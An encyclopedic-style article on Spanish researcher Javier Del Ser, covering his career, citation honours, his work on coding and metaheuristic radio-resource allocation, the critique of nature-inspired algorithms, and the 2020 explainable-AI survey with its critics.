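# Javier Del Ser: career and work from telecommunications to explainable and trustworthy AI

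## Education, research posts and honours

Javier Del Ser (born 1979) is a Spanish engineer and machine-learning researcher. He works at Tecnalia, a technology centre in the Basque Country, and at the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU or EHU). He is best known among researchers for a widely cited 2020 survey of explainable AI, which he wrote with Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez, Francisco Herrera and others. He came to that subject late, after starting in telecommunications and working on optimization for a long time.

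A few terms come up throughout his work. A machine-learning model is a program built from examples instead of handwritten rules. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical settings until its outputs fit the data. The model is a black box if a person cannot directly follow how it gets from input to output, as with a neural network that has millions of settings. Explainable AI, or XAI, is a set of methods that give people reasons for what an AI model does. A metaheuristic is a general search procedure that looks for good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. A haulage firm might use one to plan its lorries' routes, because there are far too many possible routes to try them all.

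### From telecommunications to artificial intelligence

Del Ser graduated in telecommunications engineering from UPV/EHU in May 2003. According to his TECNALIA profile, that November he won one of 32 doctoral fellowships from the Iñaki Goenaga foundation, a body of technology centres that chose its fellows by academic record. He used the fellowship to write his thesis at CEIT, a research centre in the province of Gipuzkoa. He also taught at the University of Navarra, as an assistant professor (2003–2005), acting professor (2006) and associate professor (2007). He received his doctorate from Navarra in 2006 for work on coding in communication networks. From August to December 2007 he was a postdoctoral visitor at the University of Delaware.

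Del Ser gives different accounts of 2008 in two first-person biographies. In his TECNALIA profile, he joins as a senior researcher in the telecommunications unit of the Robotiker Foundation, which later became part of Tecnalia. In *Dr. Javier del Ser*, an older biography on the website of UPM, a Madrid university, he is an assistant professor and researcher at the University of Mondragon from February to December. Neither biography mentions the other job. He may have held both posts at once, as he later did with Tecnalia and UPV/EHU, or he may have moved to Robotiker at the very end of the year.

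Del Ser writes that he began to specialize in applied AI while at Robotiker and Tecnalia, and that this work led to a second doctorate, from the University of Alcalá in 2013. His thesis was on using metaheuristics to allocate resources in communication systems.

His biographies give these two doctorates different names. The first is in telecommunications in the TECNALIA profile, electrical engineering in the UPM biography, and automation and industrial electronics in *Professors*, a staff page of his university research group, MATHMODE. The second is in "information technologies" in one source and "computational intelligence" in another. The universities and years match in every case, so the different names refer to the same two degrees.

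### Tecnalia and the university

Tecnalia is a centre for research and technological development whose customers are largely companies. Its website lists services that include joint projects with firms and laboratory tests of materials, food, electrical equipment and fire resistance (TECNALIA, *Anticipate The Future*). It also holds stakes in companies. Tecnalia does not grant degrees, and although a researcher there may publish as much as a university professor, a good part of the work starts from a company's or public body's problem. By November 2025, Del Ser had taken part in more than 80 projects and company contracts, according to TECNALIA's *Javier Del Ser is one of the world’s most cited scientists* (2025).

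Within Tecnalia he moved from the telecommunications unit to OPTIMA, its area for optimization, modelling and data analytics. He was OPTIMA's technology director when he wrote the UPM biography. At the time of his Tecnalia profile he was a research professor in AI and led OPTIMA's 28 people. His title in the 2025 press release is principal researcher in AI.

Del Ser became an adjunct professor in EHU's Department of Communications Engineering on 1 October 2015. Translations of this title can also mislead. The university portal's page *Publications in collaboration with researchers from Universidad Rey Juan Carlos* lists him under "profesorado asociado", which in Spain is a part-time teaching contract for people whose main job is elsewhere. MATHMODE's staff page translates this as "associate professor", which suggests a full-time academic of middle rank to an English or American reader. *Javier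 Del Ser*, an author page from the publisher IntechOpen, comes closer with "part-time lecturer".

For years, Del Ser's main job was at the technology centre, and he held a smaller one at the university. This helps doctoral students, since Tecnalia has industrial problems to work on and only a university can award the doctorate. science.eus' *MATHMODE* lists three theses from 2023 with Del Ser as supervisor. One applied machine learning and optimization to real problems in manufacturing. The other two were less closely tied to industry. One dealt with evolutionary computation for systems that learn several tasks, and the other with ways to make a learning program explore when rewards are rare.

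His present university title is distinguished researcher in the Department of Mathematics, which he most likely received in 2024 or the first months of 2025. In November 2021, TECNALIA's *The artificial intelligence expert Javier Del Ser is included by Elsevier* (2021) still placed him in Communications Engineering, and the university portal lists his old part-time title next to papers from 2024. By April 2025, when he appeared before a committee of the Spanish Senate, both MATHMODE and TECNALIA's *We have analysed the economic and social impact of AI* (2025) used the new title. The change could have come somewhat earlier, because such a portal may keep an old title for a while after the person has moved.

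The change was less abrupt than the department names make it seem. Del Ser already belonged to the MATHMODE group during his part-time contract. EHU's *Group on Applied Mathematical Modeling, Statistics, and Optimization (MATHMODE)* lists artificial intelligence among the group's fields, alongside applied mathematics and scientific computing.

He also holds an accreditation as full professor from ANECA, the Spanish agency that assesses university teachers. This makes him eligible to compete for a chair but is not an appointment to one. The accreditation is probably why some texts simply call him "professor".

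### Ties to other institutions

Older biographies add several more affiliations, most of them hard to date. The longest-standing is with the Basque Center for Applied Mathematics (BCAM), a research centre in Bilbao. Founded in 2008, BCAM is one of the Basque Excellence Research Centers and covers interdisciplinary mathematics and the training of scientists (BCAM, 2024). Del Ser was there by invitation, not as a member of staff. His title varies between visiting researcher, invited research fellow and, in 2021, external scientific member. EHU's list of his joint papers with BCAM researchers, *Basque Center for Applied Mathematics -ko ikertzaileekin lankidetzan egindako argitalpenak*, has 89 entries, including the 2020 survey, and the latest is from 2022.

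Tecnalia, UPV/EHU and BCAM also set up a joint research laboratory in applied AI. IEEE ITSS, an engineering society whose transport journal Del Ser helped to edit, names him as the laboratory's coordinator in a biography in *T-ITS Editorial Board Members*. The biography also lists him as director of the Tecnalia Chair in Artificial Intelligence at the University of Granada and senior AI adviser to Sherpa.ai, a technology start-up. It is undated, but it credits him with about 280 articles, while Tecnalia counted 390 publications in November 2021. It must therefore be older than that, which makes it weak evidence for his current roles.

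Del Ser's posts at Tecnalia and UPV/EHU are the ones we can safely call current. Both are listed in *Javier Del Ser*, his profile at ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers that he joined in 2026, and in Tecnalia's announcement of his membership that June.

The joint laboratory is still active. MATHMODE advertised a university course on AI and its mathematical foundations for March to June 2026, coordinated by the laboratory, after a first edition that drew 35 students. The three institutions also remain partners in a European project on deep learning that, according to MATHMODE, runs until January 2028. Neither fact proves that Del Ser still coordinates the laboratory or holds a position at BCAM. His connection with Granada was active until at least October 2024, when TECNALIA (2024) credited the students he had mentored there with a share in his success. The only evidence of his connection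 with Sherpa.ai is the old biography.

### Prizes and memberships

Del Ser's honours are roughly of two kinds, those based on a judgement of his work and those based on citation counts. Among the first kind is the Extraordinary Doctoral Award that Alcalá gave him for his 2013 thesis. Spanish universities give this prize to the best of their recent doctorates, so it recognises a single piece of work within one university. In 2023 the Basque Research & Technology Alliance, an association of the region's research and technology centres, gave him its award for best research career, for which the field of candidates is regional. He has also received the Bizkaia Talent prize for his career and two grants (2007 and 2009) from the Spanish science ministry's Torres Quevedo programme.

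In July 2024, Del Ser and five co-authors won the best paper award at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN). This is the only one of these honours that an international conference gave for a single paper. His co-authors included Jesús López Lobo and Ibai Laña of Tecnalia and Francisco Herrera of Granada.

Del Ser became a member of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, in 2026. TECNALIA (2026) describes ELLIS as a pan-European network, founded in 2018, that connects leading researchers and promotes basic research, especially in machine learning. ELLIS lists him under "Robust & Trustworthy ML". Admission reflects his standing among European colleagues and does not recognise a particular result.

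### What the citation lists count

By November 2025, Del Ser had published more than 450 journal and conference articles, supervised 20 doctoral theses and received more than 33,000 citations, according to Tecnalia. Four years earlier, Tecnalia reported that he had supervised 11 completed theses, with eight more in progress.

A citation shows that another author used or mentioned a paper, not that the paper is correct. Authors cite work because they build on it, disagree with it, or want to avoid explaining the background themselves, and each citation counts the same. Surveys are cited especially often for the last reason, as one reference can stand in for a whole literature. This matters for Del Ser, whose publications include many overviews besides the one on explainable AI. Co-authorship matters too, since a plain total credits each co-author with every citation, however long the author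 list.

Elsevier, the scientific publisher, releases the broader of the two rankings that include him, usually called the Stanford list. It covers roughly the most cited 2% of scientists. *224 investigadores e investigadoras de la EHU, entre los científicos más influyentes*, from the university's news service, Campusa, lists the measures used: the number of papers, the citations to them, the author's position on co-authored work and the h-index, the largest number *h* such that an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The ranking combines these into one score, and users can exclude self-citations when comparing researchers. Del Ser entered the single-year ranking for 2020. The 2024 edition included him in both the single-year list for 2023 and the career-long list.

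Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science citation database, has a much narrower list, the Highly Cited Researchers. To qualify, a researcher needs several papers, published over eleven years, that rank in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. Comparing papers from the same year keeps older ones from ranking higher merely because they have had longer to collect citations. According to Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2025* (2025), staff then refine the list using other metrics, qualitative analysis and expert judgement.

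Del Ser first made this list in 2025, as Orain's *Nine researchers from the universities and centers of Hego Euskal Herria* (2025) reported. It included nine researchers from the whole of the southern Basque Country that year, whereas the 2026 Stanford list has 224 from UPV/EHU alone. In the computer science category, he was one of 119 people worldwide and one of two in Spain, along with Herrera, his co-author on the survey. Del Ser called the recognition "the result of the joint work of the teams" at Tecnalia and the university.

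Press reports give different sizes for the 2025 list because some, including Orain's, reported the number of awards as the number of people. Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2025) lists 7,131 awards to 6,868 people, since some researchers qualify in more than one field.

Clarivate (2026) released the next list on 18 November 2026. 王 and 宛 (2026), in *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, counted 7,090 awards to 6,802 people and described filters against extremely prolific authors, excessive self-citation and abnormal publication patterns. These filters make it harder to inflate a citation record, but they do not check the papers' findings. Clarivate makes a new selection each year, so Del Ser's 2025 listing does not carry over, and his place on the 2026 list remains unconfirmed.

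## Two doctorates: from communication codes to nature-inspired optimization

Both of Del Ser's doctoral theses were about making better use of a communication system's limited resources. In the first, in 2006, he used coding theory to reduce the power a transmitter needs, and in the second, in 2013, he used metaheuristics to divide radio resources among many users. After that he worked on metaheuristics more generally, and in 2020 he co-wrote a critical review of the field.

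### Compression and error protection in one step

A digital transmitter normally encodes a message in two steps. Source coding compresses the message by removing redundancy, and channel coding then adds structured redundancy that the receiver uses to correct errors caused by noise. Claude Shannon's separation theorem shows that, for one sender and one receiver, the two steps can be designed independently without losing performance if the equipment can be arbitrarily complex. Because real equipment is limited, practical compressors leave some redundancy in the data, which a separate channel decoder does not use. In joint source-channel coding, the receiver uses this leftover redundancy to correct errors.

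Entropy measures how much compression is possible. Suppose two nearby sensors each send one bit per reading, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Sent separately, a pair of readings takes 2 bits. But if the sensors disagree only 10% of the time, a receiver that knows the first bit can usually guess the second. The uncertainty that remains is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits.

The theoretical minimum is therefore 1 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits per pair, averaged over a long run of readings. A similar calculation applies to a single sensor that repeats its previous reading 90% of the time. Taken alone, each bit looks like a fair coin toss, but it carries only 0.469 bits of new information given the previous one. *Iterative Joint Source-Channel Coding Techniques for Single and Multiterminal Sources* (Del Ser, 2006) covers both a single source whose successive symbols are related, called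 a source with memory, and several sources related to each other.

For a single source, the usual joint method builds the source's statistics into the decoder, so a complicated source needs a complicated decoder. Del Ser instead handled these statistics at the transmitter with the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a reversible way of sorting data. It takes all rotations of a message, sorts them alphabetically and keeps the last letter of each. With an end marker $, "banana" becomes "annb$aa". This groups letters that occur in similar surroundings, turning patterns between neighbouring symbols into stretches where one symbol is much more common than the others. The decoder can use these stretches without a model of the particular source.

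Uneven proportions can also save energy. Suppose 90% of the bits in a stretch are 0. A standard transmitter might send −1 for a 0 and +1 for a 1. Sending −1/3 and +3 takes the same average energy (0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1), but widens the gap between the two signals from 2 to 3.33, so noise is less likely to turn one into the other. Del Ser used this principle to design a transmission scheme that adjusts the energy to the proportions of 0s and 1s after sorting. In his simulations it outperformed the standard separate and joint arrangements, though he tested only particular cases.

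The word "iterative" in the title refers to decoding in rounds. The receiver keeps a probability for each bit and revises it using evidence from other bits. In the two-sensor example, suppose the noisy signal from sensor A makes a 0 look 60% likely, while the decoder for sensor B gives a 95% probability that B sent a 1. Since the sensors agree 90% of the time, B's evidence alone makes a 1 at A 86% likely (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Combining the two gives about 80% for a 1, which reverses the first guess. The channel code links this bit to other bits from A, so their probabilities change too, and some of those changes help decode B in the next round. Each step passes on only new evidence so that the receiver doesn't count the same evidence twice.

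Del Ser applied this to two kinds of network. One was the broadcast channel, in which one transmitter sends a single signal that contains different data for each receiver. Superposition coding, which layers one receiver's signal on top of another's, was the best of the strategies he compared. It worked best when the decoder used the memory in the data to recover the part meant for the receiver with the least noise.

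In a multiple access channel, several senders transmit to one receiver, as the two sensors do. For this kind of channel, Del Ser combined three tasks in one iterative receiver: undoing the channel's distortion, decoding, and using the relation between the sources. The receiver could also estimate that relation as it ran, so the 10% in the example would not have to be known beforehand. In simulations, the schemes came close to the limits calculated by assuming that Shannon's separation theorem holds. This is a strong result, but separate coding can be worse than the best joint coding when related sources share a channel, so the true limit may be further off, leaving more room for improvement.

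He kept working on these codes for some years. The University of Navarra's publication list for him, *Javier del Ser Lorente*, includes two papers from 2010 on joint source-channel coding, one of which again adapts the transmitted signal to the source.

### Sharing radio channels

His second thesis, *Study and development of advanced meta-heuristic approaches for resource allocation* (2013), supervised by Sancho Salcedo-Sanz, came out of a problem with radio regulation. Governments have traditionally given operators exclusive licences for frequency bands, but measurements in the United States, the United Kingdom and Finland had shown that much of this licensed spectrum was idle or used only in short bursts. Cognitive radios monitor the bands and transmit on frequencies that are free. Del Ser studied how metaheuristics could decide which device gets which frequency, when, and with how much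 power.

The problem is hard because there are so many possible allocations. With three channels, four transmitters have 3⁴ = 81 possible allocations, which a computer can check immediately. Thirty transmitters have about 206 trillion. At a million checks per second, trying them all would take six and a half years, and with ten more transmitters it would take about 385,000 years. A moving phone's radio conditions can change within a fraction of a second. Exact methods can skip many of the possibilities, but no known method is fast for every network. A metaheuristic only has to find a good allocation in the time available, not the best one.

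Del Ser mostly used harmony search, a metaheuristic modelled on musicians who improvise together until the result sounds right. It works as follows:

1. Fill a "harmony memory" with a few candidate solutions, usually random ones, and calculate the cost of each.
2. Build a new candidate one entry at a time. Usually, copy the entry from the same position in a randomly chosen member of the memory. Occasionally, pick a value at random instead.
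3. Sometimes shift a copied entry to a neighbouring value, which the method calls pitch adjustment.
4. If the new candidate is better than the worst one in the memory, replace the worst.
5. Repeat until time runs out or the solution is good enough.

Suppose four transmitters stand in a ring, each interferes with its two neighbours, and the cost is the number of neighbouring pairs on the same channel. The memory holds three allocations:

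| Allocation | Pairs on the same channel | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,2,3) | first and second | 1 |
| (1,2,2,3) | second and third | 1 |
| (1,1,1,2) | first and second, second and third | 2 |

The search copies channel 1 for the first transmitter from any row, channel 2 for the second and third from the middle row, and channel 2 for the fourth from the bottom row. The result, (1,2,2,2), has a cost of 2, which is no improvement. But if pitch adjustment shifts the third entry from 2 to 3, the allocation becomes (1,2,3,2). No neighbours share a channel, so the cost is 0 and the new allocation replaces (1,1,1,2).

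The worst allocation supplied a useful entry because it was the only one with channel 2 in last place. The adjustment was also necessary because no allocation in the memory had channel 3 in third place. A real search usually needs many more attempts, and most new candidates are no better than the old ones.

Del Ser used the method in two settings. In one, a base station sends data to several users over many narrow frequencies, while a second, unlicensed station transmits in the same band. Each user's transmission rate must respect a set limit. Copying entries from different solutions can easily break this limit, for instance by leaving a user with almost no frequencies. He therefore added a greedy repair step, which corrects a candidate solution by repeatedly making the choice that looks best at the time.

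In the other setting, the program assigns channels to the links of a cognitive radio network to keep transmission errors low. Del Ser wrote a distributed version for networks without a central controller, so that no single node has to do all the computation. In a third scenario, a radio has to choose a method for detecting free spectrum. Here he used fuzzy logic instead of metaheuristics. Fuzzy logic works with graded rules such as "if there is little computing time, prefer a simple method" and doesn't need an exact mathematical model of the choice.

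Del Ser also supervised similar research on a very different subject, the management of forest wildfires. In February 2014, nine months after his own defence, Miren Nekane Bilbao defended a thesis at Alcalá that he had supervised with Salcedo-Sanz. The thesis, *Advanced meta-heuristic approaches and their application to operational optimization* (Bilbao Maron, 2014), applied metaheuristics to wildfire management.

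### The dispute over natural metaphors

Harmony search is one of hundreds of methods named after something in nature or human life. Others are based on ants, wolves, whales, black holes, football leagues and zombies. Critics object that researchers often rename the parts of a known algorithm, describe them in terms of hunting or migration, and publish the result as new.

Del Ser, Osaba and eight colleagues reviewed the state of the field in *Bio-inspired Computation* (2019). One of the colleagues, Xin-She Yang, had invented several such methods, including the firefly and bat algorithms. The team welcomed the growing literature but wanted researchers to turn to areas that were still neglected. They covered problems that change during the search, have several conflicting goals, or require substantial resources to test even one solution. They also called on the community to reach a consensus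 and work together on understanding how these methods behave.

A year later he helped test the critics' objection more directly. In *Comprehensive Taxonomies of Nature- and Bio-inspired Optimization*, Molina, Poyatos and colleagues (2020) classified 323 algorithms twice, once by their source of inspiration and once by how they produce new candidate solutions. If the metaphors described real differences, the two classifications should largely match.

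Grouping the algorithms by inspiration gave a different picture from grouping them by behaviour. By inspiration, 47% were based on swarm intelligence, the collective behaviour of animals such as ants and birds, 19% on physics and chemistry, 12% on human society and 8% on breeding. But more than half of all the algorithms behaved in much the same way, moving existing solutions towards a few representative ones, usually the best found so far. The classic example is particle swarm optimization, a 1995 method inspired by flocks of birds. If one candidate solution is at 2 and the best known is at 10, the next step might move the candidate to 5. This calculation is the same whether the algorithm describes its candidates as birds, buffalo or planets.

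Algorithms with the same inspiration can also behave differently. Two algorithms imitate echolocation, the way dolphins find fish by sound, but one creates new solutions by combining old ones, while the other moves existing solutions much as particle swarm optimization does. Molina and colleagues concluded that an algorithm's behaviour is "much more informative than its natural or biological inspiration".

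They judged 122 of the 323 algorithms, or 38%, to be so close to a classical method that they would count as incremental variants without their biological story. Of these, 57 were versions of particle swarm optimization, 24 of genetic algorithms, which breed new solutions from old ones, and 24 of differential evolution, which changes a solution by adding the difference between others. The remaining 17 resembled three other classical methods. At one point the paper describes variants of the top three methods as "more than half" of all proposals, but its own counts give 105 of 323, or about a third. The larger figure may have been confused with the 52% that move towards representative solutions, a much looser kind of similarity.

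The team accepted much of the objection. They wrote that biological vocabulary makes many papers hard to understand and reproduce, and asked researchers to describe each step in mathematical terms. They also criticized testing new algorithms only against early versions of classical ones, which better versions overtook long ago. They noted that many of the methods that win optimization competitions have little to do with biology.

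But they counted the other 201 algorithms as different enough to be proposals in their own right, and they did not object to natural metaphors as long as authors explain what each term means in the algorithm. Critics can fairly reply that a different mechanism is not necessarily useful. The classification also depends on how the team judged similarity, so a stricter reader could find more variants.

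The criticism also applies to harmony search, which Del Ser called "novel" in his 2013 thesis. The taxonomy groups it with physics-based algorithms by inspiration, because music consists of sound waves, but with genetic algorithms by behaviour. In the ring example, the harmony memory is what other researchers call a population, copying entries from several members is recombination, and pitch adjustment is a small mutation. This weakens the claim that harmony search is new more than it weakens the thesis, because Del Ser's own contributions there were the repair step and the adaptation to radio networks.

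The April 2024 update of *Comprehensive Taxonomies of Nature- and Bio-inspired Optimization* covers 518 algorithms and classifies more than a quarter of them as variants. That share is lower than in earlier versions, but this does not necessarily mean that newer algorithms are more original. When the survey grew from 323 to 361 algorithms, the share fell to 34% because the number of variants stayed at 122, and many of the added algorithms were years old. Del Ser and some of the same team also wrote about the subject for engineers in *Nature- and Bio-inspired Optimization* (2022), subtitled "the good, the bad, the ugly and the hopeful", in the journal *Dyna*.

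Optimization is less prominent in his recent work. Among the 2025 and 2026 papers in his TECNALIA profile, the closest to optimization is a March 2026 study that uses several criteria to evaluate combined passenger and freight transport for the last stage of deliveries. Others deal with toxic online comments, object detection and AI in healthcare. He has also used optimization in explainable AI to search for counterfactual explanations, which are changed inputs that would have led a model to a different decision.

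## The 2020 survey of explainable AI

Research on explaining machine-learning models began to grow quickly in 2017, and different groups used different words for the same things. Del Ser and eleven co-authors tried to organize this literature in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), which appeared online before the journal *Information Fusion* published it in 2020. They reviewed about 400 works, proposed a definition of explainable AI and sorted the methods into two taxonomies.

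### The authors

Four of the twelve authors worked at the University of Granada, three at Tecnalia, three in or near Paris and two at the telecommunications company Telefónica. Alejandro Barredo Arrieta of Tecnalia is listed first, Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez second and Del Ser third. Del Ser was also the corresponding author, who deals with the journal and readers. None of this shows who had which idea, so the credit for the definition and the taxonomies belongs to the group. In their acknowledgements, however, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues trace some of the survey to an earlier paper on responsible AI by Richard Benjamins and Alberto Barbado, the two Telefónica authors, and D. Sierra.

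Francisco Herrera, of Granada's institute for data science and computational intelligence (DaSCI), had already worked with Del Ser on nature-inspired optimization and had co-written a paper on explainable AI built from fuzzy rules. Del Ser later became a distinguished visiting professor at Herrera's university, according to Tecnalia's *Personal profile*. Díaz-Rodríguez was at ENSTA, an engineering school near Paris, at the time of the survey. She is now a professor at Granada and has directed a practical handbook with Python exercises, described in DaSCI's *UGR coordinates a manual on explainable artificial intelligence*. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and Herrera all worked with Del Ser again, on counterfactual explanations.

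### A definition that depends on the audience

The usual definition of explainable AI came from David Gunning of DARPA, the US military's research agency. He described it as a set of techniques that let people understand, trust and manage AI systems. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues thought this definition left out too many of the purposes of explainable AI. They found nine in the literature, including fairness, finding possible causes and reusing a model on a new problem. The most common was to get more information about what a model does. They listed only nine papers under trust and one under privacy.

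The survey starts from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear. Which details are needed, and whether the result is clear, depend on the listener, so the survey defines explainable AI as AI that, for a given audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". An experiment cited in the survey shows how much presentation can matter. People estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when they saw probabilities, but 46% when they saw natural frequencies, such as "3 out of 10 people".

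The survey also distinguishes interpretability from explainability, terms that many researchers use interchangeably. Interpretability is a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to a person who looks at it. Explainability is active and covers anything done to make the model's workings clear. A short decision tree is interpretable even if nobody explains it. A large neural network is not interpretable, but a separate method can still produce explanations of it.

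The definition requires an explanation to be clear but not to be true. A bank could meet it by telling every rejected applicant that their income was too low, which everyone would understand, even if the real reason was different. Elsewhere the team write that an explanation should represent the model accurately and not oversimplify it, but they left this condition out of the definition.

### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

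The main taxonomy divides models into those that people can understand directly and those that need a separate, post-hoc explanation. Transparency has three nested levels, which a decision tree illustrates well:

- **Simulatable:** the tree is so small that a person can work through all of it and arrive at the same prediction.
- **Decomposable:** the tree is too big to keep in mind as a whole, but each input and each branch still makes sense.
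- **Algorithmically transparent:** the tree is so large or its inputs so complex that people need mathematical tools to analyse how it reaches its predictions.

Every simulatable model also meets the two weaker conditions. The team classified six families of models as transparent, including decision trees and linear regression, and five as opaque, including neural networks and support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

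This list of model families fits poorly with the rest of the survey, where transparency depends on a model's size and its audience. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, count small support vector machines as explainable by design. With two inputs, the decision boundary can be drawn as a line on a chart. They point out that nobody calls linear regression a black box, even though it also becomes hard to picture with many inputs.

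For opaque models, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe six kinds of post-hoc explanation. Applied to a bank's refusal of a loan, they could look like this:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Text | A sentence naming two missed payments as the main reason |
| Visual | A curve of the predicted risk for different loan sizes |
| Local | A rule that holds only for applicants similar to this one |
| By example | Earlier applicants with similar records, and what happened to their loans |
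| By simplification | A small decision tree that imitates the bank's model |
| Feature relevance | A score for how much each input raised or lowered the risk |

The categories overlap. LIME, a popular method, makes many small changes to one input, records how the model's predictions change, and fits a simple linear model to the results. This is an explanation by simplification, but also a local one, since the linear model is only meant to work near that input.

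### One loan, three explanations

Suppose the bank's model is a neural network, and the bank refuses a loan if the predicted risk of default is 20% or more. The model predicts a 30% risk for one applicant, while its average prediction for all applicants is 10%.

The bank's analyst wants to know where the extra 20 points came from, in case the model has made a mistake. SHAP, a feature-relevance method based on game theory, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each one's effect. Say there are only two inputs. Knowing just the applicant's missed payments moves the prediction from 10% to 18%, knowing just the loan size moves it to 14%, and knowing both moves it to 30%. The missed payments add 8 points if they come first (18 − 10) and 16 if they come second (30 − 14), so their score is 12. The loan size adds 4 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its score is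 8, and the two scores add up to the 20 points.

The applicant can't do much with these scores. A counterfactual explanation would be more useful. For instance, it could say that the model would have put the risk at 16% if the loan had been €9,000 instead of €15,000. The applicant could then ask for a smaller loan.

A regulator needs to compare groups of applicants, and neither explanation provides that comparison. The survey includes three criteria for it. Independence means that the bank approves the same share of each group. Separation means that the model's error rates are the same in each group. Sufficiency means that approved applicants are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to.

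If 60 out of 100 loan applicants in group A would repay, and 45 out of 100 in group B, a perfect model would approve exactly those people. It would make no errors in either group and everyone it approved would repay, so it would meet separation and sufficiency. But it would violate independence, because it would approve 60% of one group and 45% of the other. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that a model cannot always satisfy all three criteria. Someone has to choose between them, however well the model is explained.

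In practice, the applicant may get no explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and others, who found that organisations often used explanations only internally, to look for faults. This supports the team's emphasis on audience but also suggests that the audience was usually the engineers.

### A second taxonomy for deep learning

Much of the recent research was on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The team adapted a separate taxonomy for this research from a 2018 survey by Gilpin and others. It sorts methods by what a person wants to find out.

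Some methods show how a network processes a particular input. For example, a researcher can cover one part of a photograph at a time and see which covered part changes the prediction most. Other methods examine what information the network stores. In network dissection, researchers run many images through the network and check which images activate a given unit most strongly. If those images all show wheels, the unit probably detects wheels. The last category consists of networks designed from the start to be easier to interpret.

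Barredo Arrieta and colleagues compare this to debugging ordinary software, where a programmer sometimes needs a record of the program's steps and sometimes to inspect its data. Some methods fall into one class in the general taxonomy and two in this one, or the reverse. This matters little to a reader looking for a method for a given problem, but it makes the taxonomies less useful as a theory of what explanations are.

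### Is explainability enough for responsible AI?

In the last part of the survey, the team discuss responsible AI, which they define as a set of principles for using AI in real organisations. Their "firm claim" is that explainable AI "does not suffice on its own". Fairness, accountability and privacy need separate work, and explanations can make some of it harder. Someone who knows which inputs matter most can find the smallest change that fools a model. An explanation may also reveal private information about the people in the training data.

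The team recommend that organisations train their staff, use questionnaires about a system's possible effects and decide who is responsible for what. They would rely mostly on employees' responsibility and reserve review committees for a few important issues, because digital companies have to move fast. This is odd in a paper about accountability, since it leaves much of the checking to the people who build the system. A few pages earlier, they report the European Commission's advice that outside auditors should always examine systems that affect fundamental rights.

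Baker and Xiang disagree with the 2020 survey that explainability is one principle of responsible AI among several; they consider it the foundation. They review studies in which explanations helped people check a system's fairness, robustness and safety. Their criticism that the survey overlooks robustness goes too far, because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write in the introduction that interpretability can expose small input changes that would alter a prediction. They also discuss attacks that use such changes in a separate section.

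The two positions are partly compatible, because explainability can be a foundation without being sufficient on its own. They conflict over privacy, where the 2020 survey's position is stronger. A bank can encrypt its customers' records without explaining anything about its model, so this protection does not rest on explainability. Baker and Xiang argue that developers can combine explanations with privacy-preserving techniques, but this shows only that the two can coexist, not that explainability is the basis of privacy.

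### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects post-hoc explanation for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because nobody would need the black box if an explanation matched it in every case. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong for one person in ten, who has no way of knowing.

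An explanation can also predict the model's output correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS. Because their model used race, they concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced the same scores from those alone. The small decision tree in the loan example could mislead the regulator in the same way if it used the applicant's postcode when the network used income.

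Rudin would use transparent models instead, and she calls it a myth that they are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Understanding the models helped her team more, because they could then find and correct errors in the data. She also reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

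Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept much of this. They cite Rudin with approval and agree that complex models aren't necessarily more accurate when the data are well structured and the inputs meaningful. They expect a trade-off only if the problem is complex and there are enough varied data to train a complex model. They also endorse guidelines under which developers should consider transparent models first.

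But in the introduction, Del Ser and his co-authors state flatly that performance and transparency trade off against each other. The survey also includes a chart of the trade-off based on Gunning's work for DARPA. Rudin had criticised a DARPA chart of this kind because it had no units on its axes and no data behind it. The team call their own version "tentative", but it also lacks units and data.

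Del Ser and his co-authors also misjudge evidence that favours Rudin. *Fairwashing*, a 2019 paper by Aïvodji and others, showed that post-hoc methods can produce fair-looking explanations for an unfair model. The survey presents this paper among methods for reducing bias, although the paper's subtitle is "the risk of rationalization".

Rudin's case is strongest for data like the bank's, where each input has a plain meaning. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which she co-wrote, proposes that nobody should use a black box for such a decision without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. The bank would have to try a transparent model before it could use its neural network. Her evidence is weaker for images, where she argues only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

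### Vocabulary, measurement and the 2023 follow-up

Confusion over terms continued after the survey. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) still found so many competing terms, taxonomies and evaluation criteria that they wrote a survey of surveys, *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, to merge them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had complained that researchers use "heatmap", "saliency map" and "attribution" inconsistently. They also use "interpretability" inconsistently, introducing it as a passive property and then defining it, on the same page, as the ability to explain something to a person.

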